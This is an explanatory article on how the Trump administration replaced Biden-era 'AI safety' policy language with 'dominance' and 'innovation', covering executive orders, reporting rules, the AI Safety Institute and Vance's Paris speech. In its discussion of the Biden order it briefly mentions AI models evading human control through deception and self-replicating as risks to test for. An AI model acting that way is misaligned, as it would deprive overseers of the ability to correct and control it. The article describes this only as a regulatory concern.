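# "Dominance" and "innovation" in place of "safety" in the Trump administration's AI policy language

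## AI safety in US federal policy before January 2025

Under President Joe Biden, the stated aim of United States policy on artificial intelligence (AI) was "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. In January 2025, in his first week back in office, President Donald Trump replaced this with "global AI dominance", meaning that the United States should lead all rivals in the technology. Over the next two years his officials used the new vocabulary in speeches, agency rules and the names of government offices, often replacing "safety" with "innovation". By late 2026 the government had resumed some of the earlier work, notably testing the most capable models, but now described it as security work.

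Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 (the Biden order) contained much of what the Trump administration set out to replace. It appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order fills 36 pages and covers subjects ranging from biological weapons to robocalls.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a president's written instruction, usually to federal agencies. No statute gives presidents a general power to issue them, but the practice goes back to George Washington and is widely accepted, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service guide. An order has the force of law only where it rests on a power the president already holds under Article II of the Constitution or an act of Congress. A president can therefore tell the Secretary of Commerce what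 to work on, but needs a law that allows it before placing a new duty on a private company. Courts can review whether an order, or the agency action that carries it out, stays within those powers.

A later president can also revoke an executive order with a signature. Trump revoked Biden's on January 20, 2025, according to the notes to the US Code in the legal database Counsel Stack. Regulations are harder to undo because an agency that has completed one under a statute generally has to go through rulemaking again to repeal it, even if the order that prompted the regulation is revoked.

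The Biden order reflects these limits. Its closing section makes implementation subject to existing law and available funding, and creates no right to sue the government over the order. Its definition of "agency" excludes independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission. Biden could instruct his Cabinet departments to act but could only "encourage" those regulators to do so.

### Three senses of "AI safety"

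AI safety is the work of preventing harm from AI systems, and officials in 2023 had several kinds of harm in mind. One kind comes from accidents and loss of control, when a system malfunctions, or pursues a goal its operators did not intend and evades their oversight. Another comes from misuse, when a person uses a working system to cause harm, for instance to design a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A third is harm to people's rights, as when a hiring tool discriminates against some applicants. Preventing each kind takes different work. Laboratory tests of the information a model can provide about pathogens have little in common with audits of tenant-screening software, and a politician may well want one without the other.

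In a speech at the US embassy in London on November 1, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to include both catastrophic risks and harms to individuals. *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) begins with AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons, which people often call existential threats. Harris then asked whether smaller harms were not also existential for the people who suffer them, such as a pensioner who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm or a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She said AI safety had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", though she did not mention loss of control by name. Because her definition included civil rights, people who objected to that part could attack the term "safety" as a whole.

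### The Biden order

The Biden order separated these subjects more than Harris did. Section 4, on "safety and security", deals mainly with misuse and briefly with loss of control, while Section 7 is devoted to civil rights. But the order sometimes combines the subjects. Its definition of red-teaming, a structured attempt to find a system's flaws by attacking it, covers discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behavior and misuse.

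The strictest provision was Section 4.2. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense, and told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or meant to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gives three examples:

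- helping non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, across a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The first two are cases of misuse, and the last is loss of control. A product still met the definition if its developer added safeguards.

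It is hard to know whether a model has such abilities before it is built and tested, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department settled on technical conditions. The reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and capacity. Running at that maximum, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

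Section 4.2 required developers to report their training plans and related security measures, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters) and how those weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests. The tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for a short list of dangers, including help with biological weapons, discovery of software vulnerabilities, and self-replication. The section did not set a passing score or require government approval before a model's release.

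NIST was to write guidelines within 270 days, "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards". It was also to extend its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems, to cover generative AI, and to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. Other parts of Section 4 addressed misuse in other ways. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require their grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The Commerce Department was to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

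Biden wrote that his administration "cannot—and will not—tolerate" the use of AI to disadvantage people who already lack equal opportunity. Section 7 of the order required a Justice Department report on AI in sentencing, parole and policing, as well as guidance on tenant screening and on discrimination in hiring by federal contractors. Section 10 required the White House budget office to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. Agencies would have to check for algorithmic discrimination, tell people that AI was in use, and offer human reconsideration of adverse decisions. In health care, the order treated discrimination as a safety problem. The Department of Health and Human Services was to set up an "AI safety program" to track clinical errors caused by AI, and to record incidents that included harm "through bias or discrimination".

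Loss of control received the least coverage of the three. It appears in one clause of the definition of a dual-use model and, as self-replication, in the interim list of tests. The first of the order's eight principles adds only the general aim that systems should "function as intended".

### The Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute

Two days after Biden signed the order, the British government opened an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, north of London. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. Governments as different as those of the United States, China and Saudi Arabia could all agree to the language of safety. The declaration covers "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and says governments also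 need to address fairness, privacy and bias. It recommends "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. The declaration was not binding, but the signatories resolved to share research, build policies suited to their own circumstances and meet again in 2024.

A smaller group met on the second day to discuss model testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the outcome, lists ten countries and the European Union, this time without China, alongside developers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

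The American contribution to this work was the US AI Safety Institute, which Harris announced in her London speech. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023), in the press release *At the Direction of President Biden*, placed it inside NIST. Its staff were to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, evaluate the most advanced ones, and work with a sister institute in Britain. The Biden order does not mention the institute, which the department created to carry out the order's assignments. Because Congress passed no law to establish it, a later administration was able to rename it twice without a vote.

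Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the first director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer, as NIST announced in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. A year after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the Commerce Department counted about 280 members in the AI safety consortium it had assembled for this work.

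On August 29, 2024, the institute reached its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The NIST release *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a memorandum of understanding with each company, under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. Government staff and company researchers would study the models' capabilities and risks together, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements. Unlike the reports required under Section 4.2, in which companies disclosed their own test results, the agreements were voluntary and let the government test models itself.

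### "Leadership" and "innovation" before 2025

During his first term, Trump issued Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), on February 11, 2019. The order made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's "leadership position" in AI research and deployment. It called for technological breakthroughs, fewer barriers to the use of AI, and protection of American technology from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". The word "dominance" does not appear in the order.

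Some of the language that people now associate with Biden appears in Trump's 2019 executive order on AI. Its second principle includes reducing barriers to the "safe testing and deployment" of AI, and its fourth concerns public trust, civil liberties and privacy. Trump also told NIST to plan for technical standards in support of "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems", and asked the Office of Management and Budget to give regulators guidance on advancing innovation while upholding civil liberties.

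Biden kept the words "leadership" and "innovation". Section 5 of his order, "Promoting Innovation and Competition", provides for easier visas for AI experts, a pilot program to share computing resources with researchers, and at least four new national research institutes in addition to the existing 25. In the same order, which also has a section titled "Strengthening American Leadership Abroad" (Section 11), Biden wrote that leadership was "not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes" and that it included building safeguards and promoting them to other countries. He also used "dominant" as a term of criticism, directing the government to stop "dominant firms" from using their hold on chips, computing power and data against smaller competitors.

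The two orders share much of their vocabulary but rank it differently. The 2019 order lists technological breakthroughs first among its principles, and the 2023 order lists safety and security first. The sequence of a list is only weak evidence of priorities, and the duties in the 2023 order are stronger evidence. The new duties that Biden placed directly on AI developers were to report on safety and security, while his innovation measures consisted of grants, visas and guidance. Trump's January 2025 order, the White House's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reused the 2019 verbs "sustain and enhance", with "America's global AI dominance" as their object.

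### The 2024 Republican platform

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, within weeks of Biden signing the order, Trump promised to cancel it and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" on his first day in office, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. The Republican Party (2024) adopted the repeal in its platform of July 8, 2024. The two-sentence passage on AI is under the heading "Champion Innovation", between passages on cryptocurrency and space. It calls the order "dangerous" and promises repeal because the order "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". The party would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform also uses "dominant", but to describe American energy production.

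The platform names no provision of the order, so readers have to infer which ones its criticisms refer to. The complaint about innovation best fits the reporting requirements. The complaint about leftwing ideas presumably refers to the sections on equity and civil rights, and perhaps to the order's concern with disinformation, given Trump's remarks on censorship. The passage does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, but repeal would also remove the order's provisions on them. According to Time, the promise to repeal the order worried some AI experts. The order had already produced guardrails for high-risk government uses of AI, in areas such as benefits, and a final rule against discrimination by AI in health programs (Defense One, 2024).

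The two parties disagreed about how safety policy affects innovation. Harris had rejected the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation. Kelly went further in the NIST release, calling safety "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation". Republicans held that the order slowed developers. Neither the release nor the platform contains evidence for its claim, and in July 2024 the reporting rules were only months old.

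Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, told the Washington Examiner that the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree", in remarks the institute reproduced in *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. This goes too far as a description of the whole order, since most of its text instructs federal agencies, which is the ordinary use of an executive order. The criticism fits Section 4.2 better, where Biden applied a defense production statute to commercial software companies. Harris herself had asked in London for legislation to strengthen AI safety. Congress did not write the reporting requirement into law, so a new president could end it without a vote.

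## The January 2025 executive orders

Trump took two steps to keep his promise to repeal the Biden order. On Monday, January 20, 2025, hours after returning to office, he signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked the Biden order along with dozens of other presidential documents. On Thursday, January 23, he signed Executive Order 14179, which set a new AI policy and told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one. Some rules ended on Monday, while others only became subject to review on Thursday, although the White House soon conflated the two orders.

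### Executive Order 14148

The Federal Register (2025) published the first order as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Its main section lists the revoked documents from (a) to (zzz). The Biden order is item (ggg), between an order about COVID-19 vaccination and one about sanctions in the West Bank. Trump later gave the number of revoked documents as 78 in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

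Trump gave no reason in the order for revoking Biden's order on AI. In the opening section he criticized diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism", and the phrase "artificial intelligence" appears only where the Biden order is listed by title. To carry out the revocations, he directed agency heads to end "unlawful and radical DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion). That instruction could apply to the Biden order's sections on civil rights, but hardly to its tests of whether AI could help with biological weapons.

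Executive Order 14148 also started two reviews. The heads of the White House domestic and economic policy councils were to examine all government actions taken under the revoked documents and rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. The national security adviser was to examine every Biden-era national security memorandum, including one on AI, and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

In a March 17, 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, Trump confirmed that Executive Order 14148 had revoked the Biden order. The Biden order had amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, and Trump reported the change citing the National Emergencies Act. He added in the letter, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), that the cyber emergency remains in effect.

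### Executive Order 14179, clause by clause

The second order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), takes up little more than a page of the Federal Register, compared with 36 for the Biden order.

In Section 1, which states the order's purpose, Trump credits American success in AI to free markets, research institutions and "entrepreneurial spirit", and writes that to keep its lead the country must develop systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Ideological bias is the administration's term for political slant built into AI systems. The order does not define it, give an example, or explain why political slant in a model should affect the country's technical lead. In *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, O'Brien and Parvini (2025) connected the phrase with Elon Musk, then an adviser to Trump,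 who had warned of "woke AI" that reflects liberal views.

The same section states that the order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives" that act as barriers to innovation, which has probably caused some of the confusion over dates. No later clause revokes anything. Section 5 refers to Executive Order 14110 as already "revoked" and sets up a review of what agencies had done under it. As O'Brien and Parvini noted, the order also does not name the policies that were holding back AI development.

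Section 2, a single sentence, makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump lists three purposes for this: national security, a competitive economy and "human flourishing", a phrase from the 2024 Republican platform. He does not define dominance or say how to measure it, such as by market share or a lead in model capability. The word "sustain" implies that the United States already had it.

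"Dominance" occurs nowhere else in the order. The title and the purpose section use "leadership" and "leader", and officials seem at first to have treated the words as equivalent. At the signing, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, described a policy "to dominate and to lead the world in AI" (Axios, *Trump signs AI and tech executive orders*, 2025). The sentence in Section 2 still matters more than the purpose section, because later clauses make it the goal of the action plan, the test for policies made under the Biden order, and the standard for rewriting the budget office's memoranda.

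The order does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "harm" or "discrimination". "Safe" and "trustworthy" each appear once, in the title of the order that Trump had already revoked. However, the new order lists "national security" as one of its three goals. An official could defend continued work on AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks on security grounds, and perhaps research on loss of control too. Work on discrimination would have been harder to defend, since the order offers no similar justification for it and the phrase "engineered social agendas" suggests opposition to it.

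**Action plan (Section 4).** Section 3 adopts a definition of AI from existing law. Section 4 gives three officials 180 days to write a plan for achieving the policy in Section 2, in coordination with the budget director, the economic and domestic policy advisers and the heads of relevant agencies. Rebecca Grant of the Lexington Institute, who supported the change, identified the three as Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser; Sacks; and Michael Waltz, the national security adviser (*Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China*). Section 4 does not specify what the plan should contain. Eric Gastfriend, director of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, told O'Brien and Parvini that the order was "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy. The plan was due on July 22, 2025, and the White House published it the next day.

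**Review of earlier work (Section 5(a)).** This clause had the most immediate consequences for agencies, and it works in stages:

- Kratsios, Sacks and Waltz were to review "immediately" all policies, directives, regulations, orders and other actions taken under the Biden order.
- With agency heads, they were to identify any that "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" the policy in Section 2.
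- Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".
- Where that would take time, officials were to grant every exemption that the existing rules allowed.

The words "or may be" set a low bar because officials did not have to show that a measure had slowed anyone down. The clause also did not require them to consider what harm a measure had prevented. The reference to applicable law kept agencies from simply dropping a completed regulation. Executive Order 14148 had already assigned a review of the same actions to the domestic and economic policy councils. The second order gave the task to the AI and security officials as well, and specified what they should look for.

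In *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy research organization, called this a 180-day review. The order sets that deadline only for the action plan and sets no end date for the review. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under Biden, called the order "backward looking" because agencies would have to re-examine programs that were already helping people.

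**Budget office memoranda (Section 5(b)).** The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 60 days to revise two memoranda "as necessary" to fit the new policy. M-24-10, from March 2024, governed agencies' own use of AI and required them to show that their tools were not harming the public or else stop using them. M-24-18, from October 2024, covered purchases of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations considered M-24-10 one of the most important results of the Biden order and expected the practical effect on agencies to depend on how OMB rewrote it.

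### The fact sheet

The White House issued a fact sheet with the second order, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025). The fact sheet is much harsher about Biden's policy than the order is, and the two differ on some points of fact.

| Subject | Executive Order 14179 | Fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
| The Biden order | "the revoked Executive Order 14110", with its full title | "dangerous"; "onerous and unnecessary government control"; title omitted |
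| Effect of Biden's policies | "barriers to American AI innovation" | requirements that "would stifle private sector innovation" |
| When the revocation happened | Before January 23 | In "today's executive order" |
| The new goal | "global AI dominance" | "dominance" and "leadership", used interchangeably |
| OMB memoranda | Revise "as necessary" | "Revise and reissue" |

The fact sheet's claim about the date is wrong, as Trump's letter to the Speaker shows. The claim may be shorthand for the whole week's work, but readers who rely on it will date the end of the reporting requirement three days too late.

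Much of the White House's wording comes from the Republican platform. The White House kept "dangerous", "hinders" and "imposes" to describe Biden's order, but said the order imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control" instead of leftwing ideas. It turned the platform's complaint about those ideas into a separate line about ideological bias. This made the main objection economic, so companies with no interest in the cultural argument could share it.

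Biden and Harris had used the language of danger for what AI systems might do to people. In the fact sheet, the White House used "dangerous" for what it described as regulation's threat to private innovation and American technological leadership. The fact sheet did not mention the risks listed in the Biden order, even to dispute them.

### What ended at once

The revocation on January 20 ended the reporting duty in Section 4.2 of the Biden order, which included sharing safety test results. Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) and Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) both described this requirement first in their accounts of the old rules. It had been in effect for about a year; Boak's *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024) reported its start in January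 2024.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would write the reporting duty into regulation. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) also covered large computing clusters. It would have required companies to report every quarter and answer the bureau's questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*. The proposal rested mainly on the Biden order, which Trump revoked, and the Defense Production Act. The act is a statute and stayed in force, so a later president could try to use it in the same way.

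It is difficult to judge how much the government lost. The companies' reports were confidential, and the public knew little about how the exchanges had worked, as the Associated Press noted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025). No one outside the government and the companies could say whether the reports had revealed a serious problem or how many hours engineers had spent on them.

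### Whether the old rules burdened developers

The administration argued that Biden had placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies that develop and deploy AI, and that the country would fall behind as a result. Supporters in the technology industry had already been making this argument. In the summer of 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen, who sits on Meta's board, warned against choosing to "deliberately hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while China pressed ahead. After the revocation, Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote in a post quoted by The Washington Times (2025) that most of the problems in AI required faster innovation. He blamed the revoked order on "AI doomers & decels", meaning people who fear catastrophe from AI or want to slow it down.

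Biden's order also drew a legal objection. The Mercatus Center, a research center that favors free markets, argued that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act beyond its text and history. Presidents had traditionally used the act to increase production, build stockpiles or prioritize certain orders for goods. In Section 4.2 of his order, Biden instead used it to collect information about software. On this view, even a light reporting requirement was a problem, because a president who could demand test results under a production statute might later demand much more.

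The usual reply is that few parts of the Biden order bound private firms. Law and the Workplace's *Shifting AI Policies* (2025) describes the revocation as "largely symbolic" for employers and for developers of the tools they use, because the order had told agencies to write reports and non-binding guidance. Even some of Trump's allies in the industry struggled to identify the harm. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale, told the Associated Press that the order was too long, but he declined to name a harmful part and said he strongly agreed with some parts.

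The reply is right about most of the order but weaker on Section 4.2, which did compel the largest developers and cluster owners to hand over information. Even there, the fact sheet's phrase "government control over AI development and deployment" is an overstatement, since developers did not need permission to release a model. The White House offered no estimate of compliance costs and no example of a delayed product. Its best argument was that the requirements would stifle innovation in the future. The proposal for quarterly reports did suggest that the duties were going to become permanent, though whether they would also have become burdensome is guesswork.

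### Work that agencies had already finished

By January 2025, the Biden administration had reported meeting the goals of its AI executive order, apart from a few tasks due that year, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that the revocation by itself had "little substantive impact". Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, told the Associated Press that the reports produced under the order already existed, that anyone could build on them, and that revoking the order would not undo them.

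That was true of knowledge already in circulation, but less so of guidance that depended on an agency's continued support. Gastfriend said agencies had frozen their work on Biden's AI policies after the Monday revocation, before the second order required them to review it. Within days of the second order, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) removed documents about the risk of discrimination by AI hiring tools from its website, Law360 reported. The Labor Department withdrew a guide advising employers to tell workers about such tools and to audit the tools for biased results.

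Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), a law firm's account of the removals, dates one of the EEOC documents to May 2023. Biden signed his order that October, so the document could not have been an action taken under it, and Section 5(a) did not cover it. The second order's effect went beyond its text, presumably because the new acting chair, Andrea Lucas, took it as a signal of what the president wanted. Employers lost the government's explanation of how to comply with the laws against employment discrimination, but the laws themselves had not changed, and an employer whose software broke them was as liable as before.

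### Biden documents that survived for a time

Executive Order 14148 left some of Biden's AI policy in place, including Executive Order 14141, which Biden had signed on January 14, 2025 to speed up the building of AI data centers. Executive Order 14141 provided for leasing federal land to developers and encouraged the use of renewable energy. Asked about it the day after his inauguration, Trump seemed unfamiliar with the order but said he would not rescind it. "That sounds to me like it's something that I would like," he said. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, suggested that Trump may have kept it because he wanted the industry to grow.

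Executive Order 14141, Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, lasted six months. Trump revoked it on July 23, 2025, in Section 4 of Executive Order 14318, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). He kept the plan to put data centers on federal land and added loans, grants and tax incentives for large projects. The new order lists equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power but doesn't mention wind or solar.

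The national security memorandum on AI (NSM-25) lasted much longer. Biden had issued it on October 24, 2024, as his 2023 order required, to cover the military and intelligence agencies that the order only partly covered. It ran to nearly 40 pages, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, and its title included both "United States' Leadership" and "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness". It also directed agencies to run pilot projects with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, so the Council on Foreign Relations thought Trump might keep much of it and cut only the regulatory and reporting requirements.

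The national security adviser's recommendations on such memoranda were due in March 2025, but NSM-25 stayed in place until June 5, 2026, when Trump replaced it with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). By then, more than sixteen months had passed since he revoked the order that had called for NSM-25. In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House said the Biden memorandum had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single vendors.

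NSPM-11 does not use the word "safety" either, but it requires some safety work. The systems that agencies adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and must go through testing and evaluation. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and take corrective action, and steerability as the ability to shape its internal behavior toward given objectives. Both are part of engineering work to prevent loss of control.

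The AI Safety Institute, which neither of the January orders mentions, also outlived the revocation and kept its name until June 2025.

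## Vice President Vance's speech in Paris

On February 11, 2025, less than three weeks after Trump made "global AI dominance" official policy, Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach to foreign leaders at the AI Action Summit in Paris. It was his first speech abroad as vice president. The summit, co-hosted by France and India, was part of a series that began in 2023 with Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Vance opened by saying that he had not come to talk about AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but about "AI opportunity".

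The administration's earlier choice of delegates was consistent with the speech. According to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), citing three unnamed sources, the administration cancelled trips by officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, including representatives of the US AI Safety Institute. The White House science office was sending Lynne Parker, its principal deputy director, and Sriram Krishnan, a senior adviser on AI.

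### The four aims

Vance announced four aims near the start of the speech and came back to each later, as the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) shows.

Vance wanted American AI to remain "the gold standard" worldwide and the United States to be the "partner of choice" for other countries. He argued that the United States has every layer of the technology, from chip design to algorithms to finished applications, and promised that the most powerful systems would still be built there, on chips designed and made in the country. He welcomed foreign governments as customers and partners but warned them against cheap, subsidized technology from authoritarian states, which he said meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, although Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, took the warning to refer to Beijing. He also did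 not use the word "dominance". The closest he came was a complaint about AI "dominated by massive players" who would use it to censor people.

Vance said that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He attributed the American lead to an open regulatory environment and said the administration's coming action plan would avoid an "overly precautionary" regime. His examples of bad rules came from the European Union. He criticized the Digital Services Act for making platforms police "so-called misinformation", and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, for compliance costs that had led some small firms to block European users. Neither law is about AI safety. Vance did not mention the EU's AI Act, which would have been more relevant.

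The third aim was to keep AI "free from ideological bias". Vance cited American image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and the country's First World War soldiers as women. Executive Order 14179 had given no example of such bias. He promised that AI systems developed in America would be free of it and would never restrict citizens' free speech. It is not obvious how this promise fits with light regulation, since the government would have to influence the private companies that make these systems. Vance did not explain how it would do so.

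Finally, Vance promised a "pro-worker growth path". He predicted that AI would "never replace human beings" and would make them more productive, which he expected to bring workers higher wages and better benefits. He also thought a workforce trained in AI would attract jobs that businesses had moved abroad. His only commitments were training in schools and a "seat at the table" for workers in major federal policy decisions. He offered no plan in case employers did replace staff with AI.

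### The case against "hand-wringing about safety"

Vance said in a passage about electricity that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", the speech's best-known phrase, but by building, "from reliable power plants to the manufacturing facilities" that make chips. Earlier in the speech, he said that conferences on new technology tend to be "too risk averse" and that no breakthrough he had encountered called so clearly for the opposite attitude. He compared AI to the steam engine and Bessemer steel, and said this new industrial revolution would never happen if overregulation deterred innovators from taking risks.

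Anyone who expects gains on that scale has to count delay as a harm. If AI helps doctors treat diseases better, as Vance expected, then a rule that delays a useful medical tool by two years hurts patients, even though nobody can identify them. But how much caution is justified also depends on the harms it prevents, which Vance did not discuss. Neither he nor the White House fact sheet of January named a safety measure that had delayed a useful product.

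Vance complained that too many friendly countries were losing their industry and "chasing reliable power" off their grids, when AI needed both. His point about power plants is a strong argument about energy policy but a weaker one against safety work, because testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon takes very little of what a power plant needs. The Biden administration had pursued safety and construction at the same time, with its reporting rules and its order on data centers. The two do compete for political leaders' attention, and that may be all Vance meant.

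### Who was asking for safety rules

Vance then said that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often "the people who already have an incumbent advantage in the market", and that governments should ask whether a safety rule requested by such a company would benefit the public or the company. As in other industries, compliance costs do not rise in proportion to a company's size, so a large firm can absorb an expense that a startup cannot, and may gain from the rule even while paying for it. Axios (2024) reported in July 2024, when Vance was a senator, that he was already skeptical of AI regulation because it would entrench the big technology companies. In the Senate Commerce Committee statement *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Senator Ted Cruz similarly accused well-connected entrepreneurs of exaggerating the dangers of their own products.

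Leaders of large companies had asked for regulation. The Brennan Center's *Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation* recounts a closed Senate meeting in September 2023 at which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. By Schumer's account, everyone present raised a hand. Most of them were chief executives of technology companies. Small firms also had reason to worry about compliance. At a July 2024 hearing, Morgan Reed, who represented small app developers, said that the companies best equipped for complicated rules were "very large companies that hire large numbers of lawyers" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-732*).

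The large companies may have acted differently in private. David Evan Harris, who had worked on Meta's responsible AI team, told senators that chief executives called publicly for regulation while technology lobbyists tried to block or weaken the resulting bills, as *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety* reported. If Harris was right, a company's general call for regulation is little evidence of which rules it would accept. The speech's reception also fits poorly with the idea that established businesses wanted safety rules. Michael Richards (2025) of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, welcomed it as a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. The clearest example supporting Vance's claim is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who called the summit a "missed opportunity".

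Small firms wanted some rules. Reed wanted a single national privacy law, simple enough for a business with no compliance officer to follow. At the same hearing, a witness from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that small and medium companies would struggle to compete internationally without baseline privacy standards. Both were talking about privacy, so their testimony is only indirect evidence about AI safety.

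Whether a rule hurts smaller companies more than incumbents depends on its design. The Biden order's reporting requirement covered mainly the largest models, which few startups could afford to train, so the burden fell on the incumbents. Thresholds can still hurt smaller companies as they grow. Reed objected to the proposed privacy law's small-business exemption because a company that won enough new customers would suddenly have to comply. Vance's question is sensible to ask about any proposed safety rule, but it has to be answered separately for each one.

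### The safety concerns that remained

Near the end of the speech, Vance said he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but added that "focus matters". Accounts of the speech often leave this out. He had just described holding a sword that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution. Such weapons, he said, are dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". He argued that if free countries held back from AI because it might be dangerous, they would put at risk the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun.

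Vance did not list the concerns that remained, but other parts of the speech suggest some of them. He promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and to stop hostile governments from acquiring AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". He objected to authoritarian states using AI for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. He accepted that governments should protect children from predators online, but rejected limits on what adults may read.

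These are nearly all cases of misuse, most of them by foreign governments. The comparison with a sword fits misuse well, because the danger lies in who holds it, but fits loss of control badly, because a sword does not pursue goals of its own. Vance did not mention loss of control, biological weapons, or discrimination by hiring or lending software. The only bias he discussed was ideological. An official who wanted to continue the AI Safety Institute's work could have cited the speech to support tests related to national security, though Vance set no priorities within safety and said that the focus now had to be on opportunity.

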